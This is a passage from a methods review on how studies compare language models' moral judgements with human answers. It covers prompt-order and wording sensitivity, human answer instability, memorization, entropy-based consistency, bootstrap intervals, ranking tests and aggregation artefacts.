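| Average | | 60% | 60% |

A study that used only the first version would find the model 17 points less willing to act. Across all four versions, the model and the people have the same stance but very different response habits. The model's support averages 40% when the question is about acting and 80% when it is about refraining, while people's support averages 60% for both.

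Each person can answer one randomly chosen version of each dilemma. With 400 participants, about 100 would answer each of the four versions, and the human average for one dilemma would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. The estimated effect of reversing the question would have a standard error of about 5 points, so researchers would need to combine many dilemmas to detect a small bias in human answers.

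Studies that show each wording to a separate group of people cannot provide a human flip rate. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that such designs alone do not accurately estimate how much framing changes moral judgements. If a fifth of people switch towards an action when the wording changes and another fifth switch away from it, the average stays the same. Flip rates for models compare two answers from the same respondent, so the human figure should as well. Researchers could invite some participants back a week later to answer a different version, and others to answer the same version again. The second group would show how often people change their answers even when the wording stays the same.

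### How much people change their answers

People's judgements of one dilemma depend on which dilemma they read before it. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) varied the order of moral scenarios for professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and found order effects of similar size in all three. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they tested a larger sample of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields.

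In one scenario, someone uses a switch to divert a runaway boxcar, which kills one person and saves five. On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), the average rating was 3.2 when this scenario came first and 4.2 when it followed one in which someone pushes or drops a person into the boxcar's path. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave the two actions the same rating when the switch came first, and 56% did so when it came second. The order effect was no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion, or among participants who had to wait 15 seconds and reflect before answering.

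Wording mattered even more. When philosophers considered a disease expected to kill 800 people or a nuclear accident expected to kill 600, 79% chose the riskier rescue plan if the options stated how many would die, but only 32% did if equivalent options stated how many would be saved. This difference might be reasonable if people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved". Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that explanation, partly because the effect was weaker when people had already seen a similar problem with the opposite wording. If the explanation were right, the effect should have been just as strong.

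Many human studies present a series of dilemmas to each participant, while most studies of models start a new conversation for each dilemma. If all the participants saw the dilemmas in the same order, any effect of that order becomes part of the human standard. Researchers collecting new human data should therefore randomise the order. Those who reuse old data can at least give the model the same series in a single conversation and check whether its judgements change.

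People also change their answers when the question stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had 288 people rate the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. On the footbridge dilemma, one of the steadier ones, 10% of people moved from one side of the scale to the other, and on another dilemma 20% did. In a summary of the work, *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), they report testing three explanations and finding evidence for none. One was that dilemmas about sacrificing lives are unusually hard, but other moral questionnaires had similar correlations.

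*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured this instability more closely. It asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney and repeated six of the choices up to 20 times over two weeks, rearranging the patients and their details on the screen. On three choices where nearly everyone agreed, the 52 people in the main analysis gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time. On three disputed choices, they gave it 86% to 88% of the time. People were less consistent when, by their own standards, the two patients seemed about equally deserving, and they took longer to give an answer that differed from their usual one.

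These figures limit how well any model can score. Suppose a person gives their usual answer to a disputed question 87% of the time. A model that always gave that usual answer would match a single recorded answer 87% of the time. A perfect copy of the person, which varied just as much, would match it less often:

0.87² + 0.13² = 0.77

Across the whole sample the figure would be nearer 80%, because some people were much more consistent than others. A person asked twice about a disputed choice would therefore give different answers about one time in five. This is a rough human baseline for the flip rates of models. It is close to the 16% to 25% that Oh and Demberg found for Llama 3.1 70B, although their dilemmas were different and included some that people would find easy.

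The ceiling is much lower for a model that gives everyone the same answer. In the three disputed kidney choices, people chose the more popular patient 63%, 53% and 72% of the time. A fixed set of answers could therefore match at most 63% of their choices on average, so a model that matched 60% would be close to the maximum.

Scores based on averages have a higher ceiling because changes in individual people's answers mostly cancel out in a large group, which is why a correlation of 0.90 with country averages is possible. The retest correlation of 0.66 would limit even a perfectly steady model to a correlation of about √0.66, or 0.81, with one person's ratings on a single day. Researchers can estimate the ceiling for their own study by asking some participants the same questions twice, and should report it beside the model's score.

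### Matching the majority or the spread

In one dilemma used by Barabadi and colleagues, 47% of participants would have moved their dying son to a better hospital even though he would fatally infect nurses there. Both models and a narrow majority of participants opposed the move.

To account for such large minorities, Russo and colleagues compared the models' answers with the spread of human answers. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from Am I the Asshole, with about 32 human judgements of each, and asked every model about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it. Their score is the difference between the percentage of human judgements and the percentage of model answers in which the behaviour was acceptable, expressed as a proportion. For the GPT models, the average difference was 0.25. It was small where at least 90% of people agreed and rose to about 0.34 where they were almost evenly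 split.

Russo and colleagues conclude that models reproduce human judgements only when people largely agree. Some of this pattern results from how the gap is calculated. A model that always sides with the majority has a gap of 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.45 when 55% do. On the evenly split dilemmas, tossing a coin 32 times would give an average gap of less than 0.10, far smaller than the models' average gap.

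The gap measures how much a model's answers vary as well as how closely they follow human opinion. Raising only the temperature, from 0 to 1, reduced the average gap from 0.34 to 0.25 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.41 to 0.29 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Studies that use such a score should report it at more than one temperature, where the model allows, and give the coin's score for comparison.

People and models also gave different reasons. Ten values, led by autonomy and care, made up 82% of the values the models mentioned, whereas the ten that people mentioned most made up only 35% of theirs. Russo and colleagues then gave a model a different set of values to apply on each run, sampled from those that people had mentioned on similar topics. This cut the average gap to 0.08, compared with 0.22 for the best earlier method, which pooled answers from all the models. Variety alone probably did not cause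 the improvement, because value sets sampled in the same way from six broad moral categories brought none.

A model that stands in for survey respondents should match the spread of their answers. If a model that gives advice did the same when people were split 55 to 45, it would tell 55% of users that their conduct was acceptable and 45% that the same conduct was not, so chance would decide each user's verdict. It could instead describe the main reasonable views in a single reply. Russo and colleagues tested such replies on 100 people, who found them more balanced but preferred them only 51.6% of the time. To test whether a model understands human disagreement, researchers could also ask it to estimate what share of people would approve, which does not require its own verdicts to vary.

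### Scenarios the model may have seen

Most human data on moral dilemmas come from published studies or public websites. A model's training data may include the same scenarios, perhaps along with people's answers, so a high score could partly reflect memorization.

Russo and colleagues tried to prevent this by having GPT-4o mini retell each forum post in neutral language. They kept only the 7.2% of retellings that the same model never identified as forum material in three checks. With the original posts, the models had matched commenters much better when nearly all of them supported the narrator than when nearly all condemned the narrator. The retelling also almost eliminated this difference.

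But the commenters had judged the original posts, so people and models judged different texts. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, removing the forum's language changed 21% of models' verdicts. Russo and colleagues checked that readers of both versions agreed on facts such as who the narrator was and what the dispute concerned, but did not ask them for a moral verdict, which would have shown whether the retelling also changed human judgements.

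Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took nearly the opposite approach. They reworded 30 published scenarios so that the text stayed almost the same but the meaning changed, sometimes by altering one letter. A group of 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both. These are some of the average ratings:

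| Original and reworded scenario | People, original | People, reworded | GPT-4o mini, original | GPT-4o mini, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" him, then to "shave" him | −2.94 | 0.48 | −3.90 | −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats, then rats | −2.78 | 1.24 | −3.96 | −1.59 |
| Campaigning to free "wrongfully", then "rightfully", convicted prisoners | 2.60 | −1.35 | 3.86 | 3.81 |

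The models' correlations with people fell from 0.97–0.99 on the original scenarios to 0.46–0.64 on the reworded ones. Human ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, compared with 1.25 for the psychology-tuned Centaur and 0.42 for GPT-4o mini. The average human rating changed sign on eight of the 30 scenarios, while GPT-4o mini's did not change sign on any.

The fall in correlation somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the original scenarios were easy. People rated every one clearly good or clearly bad. A respondent who gave one fixed rating to the 16 good actions and another to the 14 bad ones would have correlated at 0.99 with the human averages. Most of the reworded scenarios fell near the middle of the scale, where agreement is harder. The small shifts in the models' ratings are better evidence of the problem, because they show directly that the models largely failed to respond to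 changes of meaning that people noticed.

Schröder and colleagues argue that the original scenarios resemble common training text, and that models respond to similar wording rather than similar meaning. They did not check whether the scenarios were in any model's training data. A model not trained on the beard scenario might still treat "shave" as a misprint, even though the instructions stated that strange words were not errors. The four models are also much less capable than current ones, which may interpret such sentences more accurately.

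Researchers could separate memory from careless reading by adding two more sets of scenarios. One would paraphrase the originals. The other would contain new scenarios that were written after the model's training data was collected and that people find as clear-cut as the originals. People would have to rate every set. If a model agreed with people less on the new scenarios than on the originals, its high score on the originals would probably be due to memory. If it did well on the new scenarios and badly only on near-copies with a changed meaning, it would more likely be overlooking small changes in familiar-looking text.

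## Reporting sensitivity without averaging it away

A study that varies its prompts collects many answers to each dilemma, but readers often see only the average. Averaging over both orders of the options cancels position bias, but it also hides how often the answers changed, so researchers have to report that separately.

### Four measures of instability

In the invented results below, a model answers ten dilemmas under three prompts, and the researchers send the original prompt twice. "A" means the model would act, and "R" means it would refrain.

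| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Share "A" | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | A | A | A | A | R | R | R | R | R | 50% | |
| Original, repeated | A | A | A | A | R | R | R | R | R | R | 40% | 10% |
| Paraphrase | A | A | A | R | A | R | A | R | R | R | 50% | 20% |
| Letters as labels | A | A | R | R | R | A | A | A | R | R | 50% | 60% |

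The final score is 50% under all three prompts, so its spread across prompts is zero, even though the letters changed the answer to six of the ten dilemmas. The other four (1, 2, 9 and 10) got the same answer every time. Reporting only the spread would make the model look very robust. The repeated prompt gives a run-to-run variation of 10%, and the other flip rates have to exceed this before they are much evidence of an effect of wording.

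Which of these measures matters most depends on how people will use the result. Readers who want to know how often the model favours acting need the spread of the score, while those who might rely on a single answer need the flip rates. The share of stable items is useful only alongside the number of prompts.

Run-to-run variation can be subtracted exactly if the researchers repeat both prompts. Let p be the probability that the model acts in a given dilemma under one prompt and q the probability under another. Two runs of the first prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the second with probability 2q(1 − q). One run of each disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two quantities from the third leaves

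excess flip rate = (p − q)²

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, the two prompts disagree 66% of the time. Repeats of the same prompt disagree 30% of the time on average, which leaves an excess of 36 percentage points, or (p − q)². The excess is zero whenever the wording makes no difference, however much the model's answers vary between repeats.

### MoralChoice

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) developed an early statistical treatment of these problems in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. Their survey, MoralChoice, has 687 scenarios in which one action is clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian, and 680 in which neither is. They gave it to 28 models in six question forms, combining three templates with both orders of the two actions. One template asks for "A" or "B", another asks the model to repeat its preferred action word for word, and the third asks whether it would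 prefer one action over the other, yes or no (Shi and Scherrer, 2024, *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*).

For each form, Scherrer and colleagues measured the action likelihood, which is the total probability of all replies that mean a given action. "A" and "I would choose option A" count as the same action. Nobody can list every possible reply, so they estimated the likelihood by sampling ten replies per form for the ambiguous scenarios and five for the clear ones, at a temperature of 1. They then averaged the results across the six forms with equal weights. They note that the analyst chooses the weights and that other weights could lead to other conclusions.

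They measured uncertainty by entropy. For two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p, this is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 if the model always chooses the same action, 1 if it splits evenly, and about 0.7 if it splits 80 to 20. The useful step is to compute it in two places. The entropy of the averaged probability gives the total uncertainty. The average of the six separate entropies gives the uncertainty within a form, and the difference between the two is the inconsistency between forms. (Scherrer and colleagues report consistency, which is 1 minus this difference.) These invented models all have an average probability of 0.5:

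| Model | Probability of acting, three forms | Probability of acting, other three | Total uncertainty | Within forms | Between forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chooses by position | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Some of each | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

In the clear scenarios, six of the smallest models were unusually uncertain, for two different reasons. Three OpenAI models were confident under each question form, but their answers conflicted between forms. Three models from Google and BigScience were about as consistent between forms as other open models but were uncertain under every form. In the ambiguous scenarios, most models were uncertain, as one would hope, but seven showed clear preferences. Four of these, including GPT-4 and an early Claude, agreed closely, with a correlation of at least 0.75 between every pair.

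Shi and Scherrer sort models into four groups by certainty and consistency and note that none was both uncertain and inconsistent, but their thresholds make that combination impossible. A model counts as uncertain if its entropy within forms is above 0.7 and as inconsistent if its entropy between forms is above 0.4, and these two parts of the entropy cannot add up to more than 1.

Small samples also create some apparent inconsistency. A model that chose every answer by a fair coin toss would be perfectly consistent, but its measured inconsistency would be about 0.06 with ten replies per form and about 0.14 with five. When a model gave no valid answer to a form, Scherrer and colleagues recorded a probability of 0.5. A model that refused every question would therefore appear undecided and completely consistent, so readers need the refusal rates, which the paper reports separately.

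### Why a million answers can amount to twenty

Huang collected 1.35 million answers, but to only 20 dilemmas. Suppose a model always favours acting in 12 of 20 dilemmas and never in the other eight, and researchers ask it about each one 50,000 times. If they treat the million answers as independent, they will report that the model favours acting 60% of the time, with a 95% interval of 59.9% to 60.1%. Yet a different set of 20 similar dilemmas could easily have given 50% or 70%. Treating the dilemmas as the sample gives an interval of roughly 38% to 82%.

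The reason is visible in the formula for the variance of the average:

variance = B/n + W/(nm)

Here n is the number of dilemmas, m the number of runs of each, B the variance between dilemmas and W the variance between runs of the same dilemma. More runs of each dilemma shrink only the second term. Once that term is small, learning more about dilemmas in general requires writing more of them.

Researchers can compute the interval by resampling dilemmas, a procedure called the bootstrap:

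1. Draw 20 dilemmas at random from the 20, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the answers to each dilemma drawn, and recalculate the result.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Researchers comparing two models or two prompts should use the same draw of dilemmas for both, because much of the variation between dilemmas then cancels out. If several items are versions of one story, they should draw whole stories rather than individual items. With as few as 20 items, the interval tends to be a little too narrow.

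The mistake can be large in ordinary evaluations too. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) as finding that standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated answers to the same item.

The narrow interval can be right, though. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published statistical guidance, summarised in its *New Report*, that separates two targets. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions asked, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. In the example above, 60% is nearly exact for those 20 dilemmas but a very rough estimate for others. Researchers should state which target they mean. Resampling also assumes that the dilemmas resemble the wider population, so an interval from 20 famous historical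 cases provides little information about quarrels between flatmates.

NIST recommends considering mixed models, which are regressions that can separately estimate how much results vary between questions and between repeated answers to the same question. In its tests, language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging logical arguments. Repeated answers to the same question varied less on the table problems than on the logic problems, but performance varied more between questions. For moral dilemmas, the same analysis would show whether a model that favours acting in 60% of its answers consistently favours it in some dilemmas and opposes it in others, or gives mixed answers to every dilemma.

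### Versions, settings and plans

A result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 strongly favoured people who were crossing legally (an AMCE of 0.7), while later versions were neutral. Gemini 1.5 Flash went from strongly favouring passengers in one version (−0.7) to strongly favouring pedestrians in the next (0.7), so a paper that named only "Gemini 1.5 Flash" could have reported either result. The change in Gemini may not have been a change in moral preference, because in the scenario program that Oh and Demberg examined, passengers were always in one case and pedestrians in the other. A model that switched its preference from one case to the other would produce the same swing.

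A version name is not enough to identify a model, because a company can change the model behind the name. Scherrer and colleagues therefore recorded the time of their queries. *Do large language models rank moral values?* gives the query dates, the temperature and the method used to switch off reasoning in each model, and its authors published the raw probabilities and the code. Researchers should also record any system prompt, the reasoning effort setting and the number of reasoning tokens the model used.

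Preregistration means publishing a study's plan before collecting the data. For moral comparisons, the plan should fix the dilemmas, the prompt variants, the treatment of refusals and ties, and the result that would count as a preference. Without such a plan, it is easy to mistake a chance result for a preference. If a model has no preference and each of 20 prompts has an independent 5% chance of suggesting one, there is a 64% chance that at least one prompt will.

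A registered plan is weaker evidence in research on language models than in research on people, because a researcher can run the whole experiment in an afternoon and register the plan the next day. Recording the trial runs helps, and *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), on language models in political and social science, recommends that researchers summarise any significant exploration of other models, prompts and settings. A plan that includes models not yet released is even more convincing, because nobody could have tried them before registering it.

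### Published guidelines

Several checklists cover this kind of reporting. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) cites GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioural science published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to the copy in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GUIDE-LLM applies both to studies of a model's own behaviour and to studies that use a model as a tool. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) includes a preregistration template and a checklist. It also recommends that independent teams run the same evaluation on other model families and on later versions. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) separates required reporting from recommended reporting.

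Official guidance is less directly useful. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft open for comment until the end of March 2026, described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, builds on that draft in *Best Practice* (2026). It advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, check that they have enough items, and validate automatic scoring against human judgement on a representative sample.

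The network's document, however, is mainly about capabilities and leaves out evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which is what a moral comparison measures. It advises that evaluators may adjust a prompt until performance improves, to find the limit of a model's ability, as long as they document each change. Following this advice in a moral comparison would be harmful, because a researcher who adjusted a question until the model agreed with people would be choosing the result. It is still worth documenting each change and its effect.

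### Can a ranking describe the choices?

The most detailed study of what averaging can hide is *Do large language models rank moral values?*, published in November 2026 by Wasson, Song and colleagues. They tested whether models' choices between moral violations could come from any ranking. Rankings are transitive, so a model that judges A worse than B and B worse than C should also judge A worse than C. If it judges C worse than A instead, no scale of wrongness can describe its choices.

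One study used one-sentence descriptions of people violating one of seven principles: authority, care for others' feelings, care for their physical well-being, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. In one, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats. In another, a US ambassador jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans. The models had to choose the worse violation for each of the 21 pairs of principles. The study grouped the descriptions into six blocks, from the most severe to the least, and presented every pair in both orders.

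The five models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all with reasoning off. Five models, six blocks and two orders make 60 choice sets, each with 21 probabilities. Wasson and colleagues read these from the first token of the answer, so they had no sampling noise, but they had to leave out Claude, which does not provide probabilities.

| Test | What the 21 probabilities must satisfy | Sets that passed |
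|---|---|---|
| Weak utility | Some ranking exists that the model follows at least half the time on every pair | 36 of 60 |
| High certainty | The same, but at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |
| Random utility | The choices could come from drawing a ranking at random from a fixed mixture of rankings | 13 of 60 |

GPT-5.2 did best, passing the weak test on 10 of its 12 sets and the high-certainty test on six. DeepSeek passed the weak test on nine sets and the high-certainty test on none, so its choices usually fit a ranking, but only loosely.

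Thirty-six out of 60 is far above chance. With seven options there are 2,097,152 ways to decide the 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them, or 0.24%, fit a ranking, so a model that tossed a coin for each pair would almost never pass. A model can also fail the weak test because of near-ties. Three violations it considers about equally bad can form a circle with probabilities of 0.51, which the test counts as a failure just like a circle with probabilities of 0.99. Reporting how far each failed set was from passing would distinguish the two.

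### What reversing the order did

Wasson and colleagues compared the two orders for each model and block. In 26 of the 30 comparisons, either the ranking or the pattern of violations changed. This criterion is strict, since it counts any swap between adjacent principles. GPT-5.2's results changed in three of its six blocks, and in each only adjacent principles swapped places.

Other changes were far larger. These are the rankings in the fifth block, from worst to least bad. "Harm" stands for physical care and "feelings" for emotional care. Grok failed the weak test in this block, so it has no ranking.

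| Model | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Harm, sanctity, feelings, liberty, fairness, authority, loyalty | Sanctity, harm, liberty, feelings, fairness, authority, loyalty |
| DeepSeek | Harm, feelings, liberty, fairness, sanctity, authority, loyalty | Harm, liberty, feelings, sanctity, fairness, authority, loyalty |
| Gemini | Harm, sanctity, feelings, liberty, fairness, authority, loyalty | Loyalty, authority, fairness, feelings, liberty, sanctity, harm |
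| Llama 4 | Sanctity, harm, liberty, fairness, authority, feelings, loyalty | Loyalty, authority, feelings, fairness, liberty, harm, sanctity |

Gemini gave the same ranking as GPT-5.2 in the original order and almost the reverse in the other order. Something similar happened in all five blocks where Gemini, Llama or Grok passed the weak test in both orders. Wasson and colleagues attribute such reversals to the order of presentation, but position bias alone doesn't explain the results well. A model that always chose the same position would reverse its ranking. However, its first ranking would just be the order in which the study listed the principles, so there would be no reason for it to match GPT-5.2's.

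Alternatively, the analysis may have matched these three models' answers to the wrong descriptions in the reversed runs. The raw probabilities are public, so someone could check. Until then, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek provide safer evidence. Their answers changed in eight of 12 comparisons, mostly by much less than the other three models' answers.

### How averaging can create a ranking

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 choice sets, as many studies do. Four of the five averages passed both the weak test and the random utility test. In all four, physical harm ranked first and disloyalty last, much as in an earlier study of people. Gemini's average passed the random utility test even though none of its 12 sets did.

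They call this an aggregation artefact, a pattern that appears in the average but in none of the sets that were averaged. It can occur with only three options. In this invented example, "A over B" means that the model judges A worse than B.

| | P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) | Resulting judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| Second set | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | B over A, C over B, A over C |
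| Average | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 | A over B, B over C, A over C |

The preferences in each set form a cycle, and the two cycles run in opposite directions, but their average ranks A first, B second and C third. Averaging also hides failures of the random utility test, which for three options requires P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) to lie between 0 and 1. The first set gives 1.3 and the second −0.1, so both fail, but the average gives 0.6 and passes.

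If each set of data passes the random utility test, their average will too, because an average of mixtures of rankings is also a mixture of rankings. Averaging sets that disagree also pulls the probabilities towards 0.5, where the test is easy to pass. A pass on averaged data is therefore weak evidence that the underlying choices are ordered. With the weak test, averaging can turn passes into a fail or fails into a pass. Wasson and colleagues give the example of (0.9, 0.6, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.9, 0), which each fit a ranking but average to (0.55, 0.75, 0.45), which forms a circle.

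They slightly overstate their case when they write that the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok matched none of those models' individual sets. In their detailed results, GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is the same as the one it gave in the fourth block, in both orders. The average therefore describes some of that model's choices, though not most of them.

The agreement between the four averages may also have little to do with principles. Human raters had judged the physical harms to be worse than the disloyal acts in every block. A model whose answers depended only on how bad each act was, and not on whether it involved harm or disloyalty, would tend to rank the same principles highest and lowest.

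Researchers can still average over the two orders of a pair. The problem arises when they pool different questions before testing for structure. Wasson and colleagues tested each order alone and all 12 sets together. A useful intermediate test would be to average the two orders within each block and check each block for a ranking.

### Distance from people and model size

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto's study of 75 model configurations, reduces each one's choices in 5,000 or 10,000 dilemmas to a single number, the distance D between its AMCEs and the human ones. The 21% fall in distance with each tenfold increase in size comes from a curve fitted to the number of parameters, S:

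D ∝ S^−0.10

Size accounted for half the variation (R² = 0.50). Takemoto reads this as larger models having better moral judgement.

Distance cannot support that reading alone, because it mixes disagreement with noise. Suppose a model shares people's preferences exactly but tosses a coin on half the dilemmas. Every AMCE will be half the human value. Compare it with a model that answers consistently but barely cares about the second attribute:

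| | First effect | Second effect | Distance from humans | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.6 | 0.4 | | |
| Right preferences, half-random answers | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Stable answers, different preferences | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.87 |

The distances are the same, although one model needs to answer more consistently and the other needs to change its priorities. Cosine similarity distinguishes the two models because it compares only the relative sizes and directions of the effects. It does not measure how strong the preferences are, so studies should report it alongside the distance and a flip rate from repeated prompts.

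If a share α of a model's answers is random and the rest follow human preferences, its distance from humans is α times the length of the human vector. This distance would shrink as the model became less erratic, even if its preferences never changed. A model that answered every question by coin toss would have nine AMCEs of zero, which would put it about 1.1 to 1.2 from the rounded human values in bin Ahmad and Takemoto's article. In that study, Claude 3 Opus scored 1.2 and one small Gemma model scored 2.0, so random answers would have been about as close to human judgements as Claude 3 Opus's and much closer than the Gemma model's. Any table of such distances should include the score for random answers.

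Takemoto also found that models with extended reasoning made judgements closer to people's. The fitted coefficients imply that the distance was about 30% smaller for a model with one billion parameters and about 9% smaller for one with 100 billion. Extended reasoning may have improved the models' moral judgement, but the same pattern would be expected if it mainly reduced noise and position bias, and small models had more of both.

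The "law" in the title is loosely supported as well. A simple logarithmic curve fitted almost as well as the power law (R² of 0.47 against 0.50), and the sizes of the proprietary models are estimates. Many of the 75 configurations are versions of one model, or the same model with reasoning on and off, so they are not independent observations. Takemoto partly accounts for this with a mixed-effects model that groups configurations by family.

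It is unclear whether the scenarios were balanced. Takemoto's first article describes "constrained randomization" but does not state how often each side of a comparison came first. bin Ahmad and Takemoto write that they balanced the scenarios for complexity and clarity, which is different from balancing the order of the sides. They reused the first study's results for its four models, so those results probably have the imbalance that Oh and Demberg found. Takemoto may have corrected the program for the other models without mentioning it.

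Balanced scenarios would remove the false preferences, but the distance would still be ambiguous, because a habit of choosing one position would then pull every AMCE towards zero, just as answering at random does. Sending each model a few hundred of the dilemmas several times, in both orders, would show how much of the 21% comes from steadier answers.

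## What unstable answers show about a model's values

Research on the values of language models has two strands, according to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026). One treats a model as a coherent entity with stable values. The other tests whether those values survive a change in how researchers measure them, and often they do not. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, changing the order or labels of the options was enough to reverse many apparent preferences. It is tempting to conclude that the models have no moral preferences at all. Written out in full, the argument is:

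1. A model holds a moral preference only if it answers the same moral question the same way each time.
2. Two prompts that differ only in wording or layout ask the same moral question.
3. The model answers the two prompts differently.
4. Therefore, the model does not hold that preference.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise needs qualifying.

### Testing the premises

Taken literally, the first premise would also imply that people lack moral preferences, because they sometimes change their answers to disputed dilemmas. A preference is better understood as a tendency that other influences can strengthen or weaken. Suppose a model saves the larger group 95% of the time when that group comes first and 65% of the time when it comes second. Its position bias is 0.30, but its stance is 0.60, so the number of lives clearly affects its choices. A more reasonable premise is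 that a model has a preference only if the content of the options keeps shifting its answers in the same direction when the wording and layout change.

The second premise holds for option order but not for every rewording, since a change of narrator can give a reader good reason to judge differently. It can also fail because the model misreads one of the prompts, and a reversed answer is then not evidence that the model lacks a preference. Testing the third premise requires a comparison with repeated runs of one prompt.

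With these repairs, the argument still reaches only one preference, in the formats tested. Broader conclusions need more evidence:

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The study did not measure a preference | Wording or layout affects the result about as much as content does |
| The model has no preference on this question | The stance is near zero in several formats, and the model handles obvious items correctly in each |
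| The model has no moral preferences | The same holds for a wide range of questions, including easy ones |
| The model cannot reason morally | The model also gives poor reasons and responds badly to relevant facts |

Most studies of unstable answers support only the first conclusion. Even if a study established the third, the last would not follow, because a good reasoner could find many dilemmas evenly balanced. A model could also have firm preferences without any reasoning behind them.

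Language models represent some moral distinctions internally, which counts against the broadest conclusions drawn from unstable answers. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that identified moral foundations from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Moral foundations are broad kinds of moral concern, such as care and fairness. The article describes these representations as potentially brittle and biased. A distinction can also be present in the activations without influencing the answer.

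### The sceptical case from cultural values

Khan and colleagues make a strong case for scepticism in their study of cultural alignment, or how closely a model's answers reflect the beliefs common in a culture. They tested three assumptions behind such research: that alignment does not depend on the test's design, that alignment on some issues predicts alignment on others, and that a prompt can make a model adopt a particular culture's views.

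In one study, researchers gave five leading models of the time 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the answer scale, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important", and varied whether the models had to answer with the number or the words. These trivial changes in format often shifted a model's answers, on average, by more than the typical difference between countries, a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

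A position or label bias alone could produce such a shift, and averaging the two versions could still reveal a stance. The experiment therefore shows only that a single layout is unreliable. This objection applies less to Khan and colleagues' test on the value of lives in different countries, because they asked about every pair in both directions and the ranking still disappeared once a neutral option was available.

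They also looked for values in a practical task. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters into pairs that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models rated 600 pairs. The ratings changed when the models had to explain their ratings, used a scale of a different length, or judged each letter separately. They also changed when the prompt described the model as a job applicant or a career coach instead of a hiring manager. Some of these differences between prompts go beyond formatting, because explaining a judgement can improve it, and an applicant may want something different from a letter than an employer does.

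The evidence on the other two assumptions is less relevant to whether models have values. Grouping countries by only a few of the six cultural dimensions matched the grouping by all six at close to chance level, but this was also true of the human data. When the researchers told models to answer as a typical person from a given country, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. However, national averages lie close together, so an actual citizen's answers might also be further from the averages than the averages are from each other.

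Khan and colleagues conclude that models' answers result largely from how researchers ask the questions. They write that their work does not show such evaluations to be "fundamentally invalid", and accept that stable values may exist in narrow cases. Their position implies a standard of invariance, under which researchers should attribute a value to a model only after the result has survived reasonable changes of format. They recommend red-teaming, which means deliberately searching for a format that makes the finding disappear.

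### Objections to the sceptical case

People's moral judgements also change with the wording and order of questions, so a single changed answer does not prove that a model has no values. However, instability in people does not make an unstable measurement of a model more accurate. Models and people can also be unstable in different ways. Cheung and colleagues found a lean towards "no" in most models but not in people.

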